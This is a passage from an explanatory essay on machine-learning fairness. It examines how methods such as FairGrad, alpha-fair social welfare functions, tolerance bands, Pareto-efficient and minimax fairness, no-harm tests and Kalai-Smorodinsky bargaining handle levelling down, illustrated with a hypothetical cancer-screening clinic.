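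The differential fairness score worsened in eight of the ten cases where both groups did worse, but improved in the other two. One of those involved FairGrad, a method that adjusts the weights of groups during training. On CelebA, FairGrad raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% in the best-off group and from 36% to 39% in the worst-off group, yet the score improved from 0.36 to 0.34.

The alpha-intersectional fairness score did worsen in this case, from 0.31 with ordinary training to 0.40 with FairGrad. But the reported scores appear to come from the printed formula, which contains the mistake. For ordinary training, that formula gives about 0.29, close to the reported 0.31, while the corrected formula gives 0.57. The corrected formula would give FairGrad 0.52, making it fairer than ordinary training by this measure. The evidence of harm therefore comes from the groups' rates, and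 the new score adds little to it.

Fairness methods helped more when there were fewer groups. On CelebA, the best method improved the worst-off group's rate over ordinary training by 26 points with one attribute and by three points with four. The paper attributes the worst-off group's worsening results to the shrinking number of training examples per group.

*Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (2024) describes a method for generating the missing examples. The method creates data for European American men under 45, for instance, by combining examples from three larger groups: European American men, men under 45 and European Americans under 45. On the hate speech data, the false positive rate fell from 18% to 6% in the best-off group and from 46% to 36% in the worst-off group.

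Balanced accuracy, which also depends on recall, stayed at 81%, so if false positives fell across the whole population, recall must have fallen too, and the model probably missed more hate speech. On CelebA, both groups' false positive rates also fell, but balanced accuracy dropped from 81% to 76%. The paper repeats the formula for alpha-intersectional fairness unchanged and applies it only to false positives, so its scores reflect neither the mistake nor the missed cases.

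### Social welfare functions

Economists have a long-standing way to favour the worse-off without rewarding anyone's loss. A social welfare function combines people's utilities, numbers that represent how well off they are, into one figure. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, study a family of these called alpha fairness, whose α is unrelated to the one above:

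W = (1 / (1 − α)) × sum of u^(1 − α), if α is not 1

W = sum of log u, if α is 1

Here u is a person's utility, which must be positive, and a higher W is better. A small gain to someone with utility u raises W by u^(−α) times that gain. That multiplier is always positive, so a loss alone can never raise W. When α is above zero, a gain counts for more the lower u is. When α is 1, a gain to someone with a utility of 1 counts four times as much as the same gain to someone with a utility of 4. When α is 2, it counts 16 times as much.

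When α is 0, W is total utility. When α is 1, the rule is proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the utilities. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin. The table applies these three cases to the clinic, using each group's recall as a rough stand-in for its utility.

| Model | Recall in A and B | Total (α = 0) | Product (α = 1) | Lowest (maximin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
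| Up | 0.90, 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Wide | 0.98, 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Middle | 0.80, 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Start | 0.90, 0.70 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Down | 0.70, 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Both Worse | 0.60, 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Start scores better than Down for every finite α, and Wide always scores better than Start. But the choice of α matters when one group gains and another loses. Wide scores better than Middle until α reaches about 10.6. Above that, B's lower miss rate under Middle outweighs A's higher one.

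Chen and colleagues apply the function to individuals instead of groups. Each person has a baseline utility and a benefit from being selected, and a decision-maker with a fixed number of places selects the people whose selection would raise W most. Suppose a lender can approve only one of two applicants, one with a baseline of 4 who would gain 3 and one with a baseline of 1 who would gain 2. With an α of zero, the lender approves the richer applicant, who gains more. With an α of 1, approval adds log(7/4), or 0.56, for the richer applicant and log(3/1), or 1.10, for the poorer one, so the lender approves the poorer applicant.

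They then ask when this rule leads to demographic parity. In one of their scenarios, members of a disadvantaged group gain somewhat less from selection, and the decision-maker selects 60% of everyone. Parity results when α is 0.833. With proportional fairness, the rule selects a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the other. The other group's selection rate falls as α rises, because the number of places is fixed.

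In another scenario, selection would harm a third of the disadvantaged group, as when people lose their homes after taking mortgages they cannot repay. If the lender approves 80% of all applicants, no value of α leads to parity, because parity would require approving some people whom a loan would harm. Those approvals would improve a demographic parity score.

A drawback of this approach is that someone has to assign values on a common scale to a missed cancer, an unnecessary scan and the patients' circumstances before screening. These social welfare functions are also prioritarian, so they give no value to equality itself. Someone who does value equality could add the gap, with a weight below one half, to the mean error. That score also never improves when some people lose and nobody gains.

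### Tolerance bands

A developer can also keep the gap out of the score and require only that it stay small. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose minimising a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a tolerance τ of each other. They prefer this to exact equality because a developer can choose τ so that at least one model qualifies, and because the looser condition can allow higher accuracy.

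Exact equality can be impractical. If the test data contain 100 ill people in one group and 97 in the other, the two groups can have equal false negative rates only at 0% or 100%. Allowing a difference of one percentage point removes this problem.

Wu and colleagues start from an objective with separate weights for false negatives and false positives, so that people can debate how bad each error is. But their final formula includes only false negatives, so flagging everyone would minimise it. The formula needs to include false positives too, and their weight can determine whether a model looks better or worse. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), models with smaller gaps in selection rates were less accurate but made far fewer false negatives in every group.

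A tolerance reduces levelling down but does not prevent it. The table approximates the loss of accuracy as before, with a separate threshold for each group.

| Requirement | FNR in A | FNR in B | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of zero | 20% | 20% | 100 |
| Gap of at most 5 points | 17.5% | 22.5% | 56 |
| Gap of at most 10 points | 15% | 25% | 25 |
| Recall of at least 0.8 | 10% | 20% | 50 |

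As the tolerance grows, A's loss and B's gain shrink by the same amount. The recall floor of 0.8 gives both groups better results than the five-point tolerance and reduces accuracy less.

Wu and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that a tolerance of five points lets a bank keep wrongly rejecting Black applicants up to five points more often than white ones. The most accurate model will usually use the whole tolerance, as in the table. The condition would also let the bank wrongly reject Black applicants five points less often than others, which Wu and colleagues expect would be legally controversial as a form of affirmative action.

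Some developers apply the tolerance to accuracy instead. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) considers only models whose accuracy is within five points of an ordinarily trained model's, then selects the one with the best value of a chosen fairness metric, breaking ties by accuracy. Under this method, the rule that clears everyone would beat Start, because its gap is zero and it is only one point less accurate.

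With a tolerance on the gap, the result depends heavily on which models are available. Minimising errors works among the models that qualify, so a clinic with all six screening models and a five-point tolerance would choose Up. But the tolerance excludes models before anyone compares their errors. If the clinic had only Start, Wide and Down, the gaps of Start and Wide would be too large, and it would have to choose Down. Down misses 60 patients, while Wide misses 27 and is better for both groups.

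## Ruling out models that leave a group needlessly worse off

If the clinic had only Start, Wide and Down to choose from, it could avoid Down by comparing each group's errors before comparing gaps. Wide is better than the other two for both groups, so the clinic would discard Start and Down.

The same filter, applied to all six screening models, removes Start, Middle, Down and Both Worse, because Up is at least as good as each of them for both groups and better for at least one. Up and Wide remain, because Up is better for B and Wide is better for A. Both are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available model is better for one group and at least as good for the other. If the clinic then applies a gap metric to these two, it will choose Up.

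Some proposals compare a model with every available alternative in this way, while others compare it with a single baseline, often the model already in use. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a clinic replaced Wide with Up, the new model would be efficient but would miss eight more of A's cases than Wide did.

### Efficiency first, fairness second

Balashankar and colleagues call their criterion Pareto-efficient fairness. It measures how far each group falls short of its own best result:

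shortfall of group k = 1 − (result of group k / best attainable result for group k)

The fairest efficient model is the one whose shortfalls vary least between groups. Suppose the best attainable false negative rates are 2% in A and 10% in B, so the best recalls are 0.98 and 0.90. Under Up, A's shortfall is 1 − 0.90/0.98, or 0.08, and B's is zero. Under Wide, A's is zero and B's is 1 − 0.75/0.90, or 0.17. Up's shortfalls are closer together, so Up is fairer by this criterion.

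Without the restriction to efficient models, Both Worse would be chosen, because the shortfalls for Both Worse, 0.39 and 0.33, are even closer together, and the difference between shortfalls is itself only a gap between groups.

Finding every efficient model is impractical, so in training the method replaces the restriction with a penalty:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × [α × total shortfall + (1 − α) × variance of the shortfalls]

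λ is the weight of the whole penalty, and α divides it between the total and the variance. With two groups, harming one group alone can lower the penalty if α is small, but never if α is one half or more. To estimate a group's best result, the method trains a model on that group alone, then raises the estimate if a model trained on everyone does better.

The table gives accuracy for four groups in the Adult income data, defined by race and sex.

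| Training | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 88.3% | 81.8% | 78.4% |
| Penalty for unequal accuracy | 85.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| Pareto-efficient fairness | 93.5% | 91.5% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary, with a smaller network | 92.9% | 91.4% | 84.9% | 80.9% |

The penalty for unequal accuracy lowered accuracy in all four groups, and Pareto-efficient fairness raised it in all four. But the last row, from a separate test of network size, shows that ordinary training with a one-layer network instead of a three-layer one did almost as well for two groups and better for the other two. With the one-layer network, Pareto-efficient fairness gave every group worse results than ordinary training did. Much of the apparent gain therefore seems to come from a poor choice of network for the comparison.

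The paper's overall figures are also hard to trust. The paper reports 63.0% overall accuracy for ordinary training, although no group is below 78%, and an average cannot be lower than all of its parts. By the same figures, the false negative rate rose from 74.7% to 83.0% under the new method. On two smaller datasets, the method was more accurate overall than two other fairness methods but less accurate than ordinary training (71.1% against 74.9% for credit, and 87.9% against 93.9% for heart attacks), so at least one group in each dataset must have lost accuracy compared with ordinary training.

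In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) also consider only efficient models, which they describe as doing "no unnecessary harm", but then select the one with the lowest worst-group error. Considering only efficient models breaks the tie between Start and Down that a plain worst-group score leaves. As with plain minimax training, no group would do better under a model with equal errors. If a law demands equal errors anyway, the developer can start from their model and worsen the other groups' results until they match the worst-off group's. Every group still does at least as well as under any other model with equal errors, and policymakers can see exactly how much worse the other groups do because of the requirement.

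Under certain conditions, every efficient model minimises some weighted sum of the groups' errors, so the algorithm searches for the model by adjusting the weights. It trains a model with one set of weights, then moves weight towards any group whose error is still at or above the lowest worst-group error found so far.

They tested it by predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. They defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died, so accuracy among patients who died is the recall for those patients.

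| Model | Accuracy, all patients | Average of the eight groups | Worst group | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax Pareto, then equalised | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The final step is levelling down. It narrowed the largest difference by almost six points and lowered the average group's accuracy by six, while the worst group gained nothing. By contrast, the step from ordinary training to the minimax model lowered overall accuracy by 13 points but nearly quadrupled accuracy in the worst group. Ordinary training also minimises a weighted sum of group errors, with each group weighted by its share of the patients, so in theory both models are efficient. An efficient model can still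 leave some groups much worse off than another efficient model would, as long as other groups benefit.

### Choosing the fairness metric afterwards

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, let the developer pick any fairness metric and then look for the efficient model that scores best on it. The problem has two levels:

choose the weights λ to minimise unfairness(h_λ), where h_λ is the model that minimises λ_A × loss in A + λ_B × loss in B

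The inner level keeps the model efficient, and the outer level adjusts the groups' weights to improve the metric. A fairness penalty added directly to the training loss does not ensure that the model stays efficient. Tanji and colleagues trained models on three samples of American employment data with increasingly strong penalties for unfairness. The models moved away from the efficient set, so the developer could have improved results for men or women without making the other group's worse.

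The two-level method would exclude Narrow, the hospital's model with the smallest gap, because another available model has lower error for both groups. Someone who values equality enough to accept losses for everyone would object.

The guarantee applies only when each group's loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with standard regularisation satisfies this, but neural networks generally do not. The model is also guaranteed to be efficient only in the loss used for training. A model can be efficient in cross-entropy while another misses fewer cases in both groups, so the clinic would still have to compare false negative rates.

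Plain worst-group training can produce an inefficient model even when the groups' losses are convex, contrary to what Tanji and colleagues state. For example, if B's loss is the same under every available model, worst-group training will accept any loss for A that is no higher than B's. Han and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring strict convexity, which rules out a constant loss.

### Comparing a model with a baseline

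A no-harm test requires that

error of the new model in group k ≤ error of the baseline in group k, for every group k

With Start as the baseline, Up and Wide pass. Down and Both Worse fail. Middle also fails, because it misses ten more of group A's cases than Start does.

In *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, Ghai (2023) argues that closing a gap should leave no group worse off than before, and proposes a training penalty to encourage this. Ghai had applied up to three fairness methods in succession to models for four datasets. With three methods, 12% of the group gaps were below 0.01, compared with 2% with none. But the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 69% to 61% in the privileged groups and fell further, from 63% to 49%, in the unprivileged groups that the methods were meant to help.

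A no-harm test is easy to pass if the baseline is bad. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, therefore first tuned ordinary training carefully on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they found the best result any ordinary model achieved for each group, then chose as the baseline the model whose results were closest to both of these. They compared 13 other methods with this baseline, using accuracy for most tasks and AUC for the two medical ones.

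For each method, they first looked for a version that helped both groups on validation data. If they found none, they accepted one that helped only the worse-off group or, failing that, one that harmed both. The table counts the outcomes on the test data. It covers 90 comparisons because one method could not handle one of the datasets.

| Change from the baseline | All methods | Penalty on the gap | Random image distortions |
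|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups did better | 29 | 0 | 7 |
| Only the worse-off group did better | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Both groups did worse | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the better-off group did better | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups did worse in 43% of comparisons, although the researchers had tried to avoid this. Penalizing the gap harmed both groups on five of the seven datasets. For skin lesions, it narrowed the gap in AUC between younger and older patients from 4.1 to 3.1 points but lowered the worse-off group's AUC from 84.7% to 82.6%.

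The best method, which randomly distorts the training images much as Zietlow and colleagues did in one of their tests, was not designed for fairness. Tan and colleagues credit it with consistent gains in parity, and its demographic parity scores improved on five datasets. But the gap in accuracy or AUC widened on five of the seven, because the better-off group gained more. These are real examples of Wide, and a developer who compared models by that gap would have kept the baseline each time. Some of the gains are only a tenth or two of a percentage point, though, and may be due to chance.

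Passing a no-harm test on one sample is weak evidence of passing it on another. The result on validation data matched the result on test data in only 49 of the 90 comparisons. One method, deep feature reweighting, helped both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two of the test sets.

Tan and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, without training them for the tasks. On one dataset, LLaVA 1.6 with 34 billion parameters had a gap of only 0.7 points, against 4.3 for the baseline, but it was about nine points less accurate overall and did worse on both groups. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. LLaVA's average gap rose from 3.9 points with 7 billion parameters to 7.3 with 34 billion. Its average worst-group accuracy also rose, from 66.1% to 66.9%, so the gap widened because the groups improved by different amounts.

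### A separate model for each group

Up finds 90% of B's cases and Wide finds 98% of A's. If the clinic may use group membership, it can screen A with Wide and B with Up. It misses 2% of cases in A and 10% in B, or 12 patients in all, provided that false alarms within each group stay the same. Compared with using either model alone, this is better for one group and no worse for the other. But the gap is eight points, so a gap metric would still rate using Up for everyone as better, even though that misses eight more people.

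*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) develops a method for training classifiers separately for each group. For each group, the developer trains several classifiers that select different numbers of people, then picks the combination with the lowest joint loss. The joint loss can include a fairness term, so separate training does not by itself rule out levelling down.

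Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) added preference guarantees. Each group should do at least as well with its own classifier as it would with a shared one or with another group's. In the clinic, A would choose Wide and B would choose Up, so neither has reason to complain. The guarantees do not require the two groups to have equal results.

But each separate classifier has less data to learn from. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) tested separate classifiers without the preference guarantees. They worked well on datasets with balanced groups. On the skin-lesion images, no separate classifier improved on the shared model, whether the groups were defined by sex or by age, so the method used the shared model for everyone. Martinez and colleagues prefer a single model partly because what it learns from one group can help another. A single model also does not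 need anyone's group to make a decision.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends the idea to data that do not record group membership. The algorithm forms its own groups and gives each one a classifier that works better for it than the other groups' classifiers do. A guarantee for these groups does not necessarily hold for demographic groups such as women or Black patients.

### Relative improvement as a bargain

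Han and colleagues' method measures each group's improvement over a baseline as a share of the improvement that group would get at its best result. It then maximises the lowest share.

This follows a rule that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 for dividing the gains from an agreement. Each party has a fallback, which it gets if negotiations fail, and an ideal, which is the most it could get from an agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of the distance from fallback to ideal, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Han and colleagues treat the groups as the parties, the baseline as the fallback and each group's best model as its ideal.

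With two groups, this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The result is Pareto-efficient.
- Swapping the groups' names changes nothing.
- Changing the units of one group's loss changes nothing.
- If new models become available and the other group's best result stays the same, a group never ends up worse off.

With more groups, no rule meets all four conditions in this form. Han and colleagues then weaken the last condition and break ties by comparing the next-lowest group shares, as in the lexicographic rule described earlier.

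They also prove that the rule harms no group relative to the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the available models. The baseline gives every group an improvement of zero, so the model with the highest minimum improvement cannot have a minimum below zero. The guarantee does not hold if the baseline is a doctor's judgement that no available model can match.

The next table applies the rule to the clinic, with Start as the baseline and best attainable false negative rates of 2% for A and 10% for B. A can improve by 8 points and B by 20.

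| Model | Improvement in A | Improvement in B | Lowest improvement | Total shortfall in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Up | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Middle | −1.25 | 0.50 | −1.25 | 0.29 |
| Down | −2.50 | 0 | −2.50 | 0.51 |
| Both Worse | −3.75 | −0.50 | −3.75 | 0.72 |

Relative improvement ranks Wide, which misses 27 patients, above Up, which misses 20. The total shortfall used by Balashankar and colleagues ranks Up higher. Relative improvement takes the lowest figure and total shortfall adds the figures up, but the rankings would stay the same if each used the other's method. Wide also has the higher total improvement (1.25 against 1.00), and Up also has the smaller maximum shortfall (0.08 against 0.17).

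The two measures disagree because they weight patients in the two groups differently. Relative improvement divides each group's gain by its room for improvement, so eight more patients found in A count as much as 20 more in B. Shortfall divides by each group's best recall, and since 0.98 and 0.90 are nearly equal, a patient counts about the same in either group. Wide finds eight more patients in A than Up does and 15 fewer in B, which is a net gain by relative improvement but a net loss by shortfall.

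Changing the baseline removes the disagreement entirely. Suppose the baseline is the rule that clears everyone, which misses 100% of cases in both groups. The relative improvement of a group is then

(100% − FNR) / (100% − best FNR) = recall / best recall

which is exactly one minus the shortfall. Up now scores 0.92 in A and 1.00 in B, while Wide scores 1.00 and 0.83, so the rule selects Up.

Han and colleagues recommend a simple baseline of this kind, such as always predicting the more common class. They also allow an existing model with fewer inputs if it has a clear meaning as the starting point, but they generally advise against one that is already a compromise between groups, as Start might well be. If the starting point were a compromise, the room for improvement would depend partly on earlier modelling choices, and a group satisfied with the compromise would have no reason to bargain.

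A simple baseline makes the score easier to interpret, but it also makes the no-harm guarantee almost worthless. Both Worse, for example, finds 60% of each group's cases, so it harms neither group compared with clearing everyone. The clinic would do better to compare each group's results with Start, rule out any model that leaves a group worse off, and rank the rest by how many patients they miss.

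Relative scores make more sense when errors are not comparable across groups. In predicting incomes, for example, the same reduction in squared error may be most of the improvement possible for one group but very little of that possible for another. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of American state, input and grouping of workers by race or sex, and found that the two groups had similar room for improvement in only 27% of them. Relative scores make less sense for missed illnesses, because a missed illness is no less serious when the model could have found many others in the same group.

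### When the baseline is unjust

A no-harm test rejects any model that leaves a group worse off than it is under the current model. If the clinic currently uses Start, it can switch to Up. If it uses Wide, it cannot switch to Up, because Up misses eight more of A's cases than Wide does, even though it finds 15 more of B's. The test would block this switch even if the clinic had arrived at Wide by spending its whole research budget on scans of A.

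The no-harm test also rules out some changes that are not levelling down, such as moving scarce appointments from A to B. This transfer fails the test because it makes A worse off, but it can be efficient, and someone who rejects levelling down can accept it. The objection that levelling down benefits nobody is therefore a much better reason to require efficiency than to forbid every change that makes a group worse off.

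The no-harm tests require an assumption that Martinez and colleagues also make, that discrimination has not affected the labels. If managers regularly turned down good female applicants, a model that accepts these women will look less accurate for women because its decisions differ from the managers'. A test based on those labels would count the correction as harm.

The clinic could choose a fairer reference point than its current model, such as the results each group would get from an equal share of appointments. It would then have to defend that choice, as it would a minimum rate.

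### Which models count as available

Whether a model is efficient depends on the alternatives. If a supplier offers only Down, Down is efficient. Up and Wide are both efficient when the clinic must use one model for everyone, but neither is when it can use a separate model for each group. The smaller network in the Adult experiment shows how an ordinary design change can give every group better results than the developer thought possible. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) and of pretrained weights affected both accuracy and fairness, while the network's depth mattered less.

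A claim that a model does no unnecessary harm is therefore only as reliable as the search for less harmful alternatives. A developer who makes the claim should list the designs, settings and data sources the team tried.

Data matter most for a group whose "best" result is poor. Balashankar and colleagues describe a study of more than 4,000 emergency patients with possible heart trouble. Several expected symptoms helped predict heart attacks in white men, but only sweating did in Black men, and no symptom did in white women. A classifier trained on these data might predict well for white men and no better than chance for white women. If no classifier can beat chance for white women with those data, a measure based on shortfalls will show no problem. Balashankar and colleagues ask whether anyone should build a classifier in such a case.

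Suppose poor scans at the clinic meant that no model could miss fewer than 25% of B's cases. Wide would then have a shortfall of zero in both groups and, measured from Start, would achieve all of the possible improvement. Both scores would be perfect, even though B's patients would be more than 12 times as likely to be missed as A's. With a gap metric or the worst-group error, the clinic would at least see the problem. Better scans could then reduce B's lowest attainable miss rate, and Wide's scores would no longer be perfect.

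Estimating a group's best result also takes a lot of data, and Balashankar and colleagues accept that such an estimate may be impossible for small groups defined by several characteristics.

### When one group gains and another loses

Pareto comparisons cannot rank Up against Wide, but they were usually decisive for two groups in Tan and colleagues' benchmark. Both groups moved in the same direction in 68 of the 90 comparisons, while in the other 22 one group gained and the other lost.

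The more groups there are, the less likely a new model is to move all their results in the same direction. If each group's result were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, two groups would move in the same direction half the time, but twelve would do so only about once in 2,000 cases. Small random changes are enough to move groups in different directions, so a strict no-harm test across 12 groups would reject nearly every new model, including most of the good ones. The clinic can reduce the problem by deciding in advance how large a loss it will treat as real and testing enough patients in each group to detect a loss of that size.

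The clinic needs another principle to settle genuine conflicts between groups. Up is better than Wide on worst-group error, total missed cases and the gap, but these measures can rank other models differently. If the only efficient models were Start and the earlier one that misses 29% of cases in both groups, the second would still be better on worst-group error and the gap, but much worse for A. Restricting the choice to efficient models would not stop the clinic from choosing it, so the clinic would still need a ceiling on worst-group error or a limited weight on the gap.

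### Losses within a group

Start and Up both miss 10% of A's cases, but they may miss different people. In the extreme case, Up finds all ten patients Start missed and misses ten that Start found. A no-harm test shows no change in A, although ten people in that group are now worse off. If these ten are mostly older women, Up has harmed a recognisable group that the clinic did not measure.

Saying that a group "prefers" a classifier can be misleading. Researchers mean that the classifier makes fewer errors in the group on average, not that anyone asked the members, and some members would do better with another model.

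A rule against harming any individual would be too strict, because almost every change of model creates some new errors. A more workable standard is based on each patient's risk before the test, given the characteristics that the clinic knows. If Up raises the risk of a missed diagnosis for older women in A and lowers it for younger men, the clinic should count that as a loss for one group and a gain for another. To find such cases, it can run both models on the same patients and look at those whom only the old model catches. If those patients share a characteristic, the clinic should add the group with that characteristic to its next comparison.
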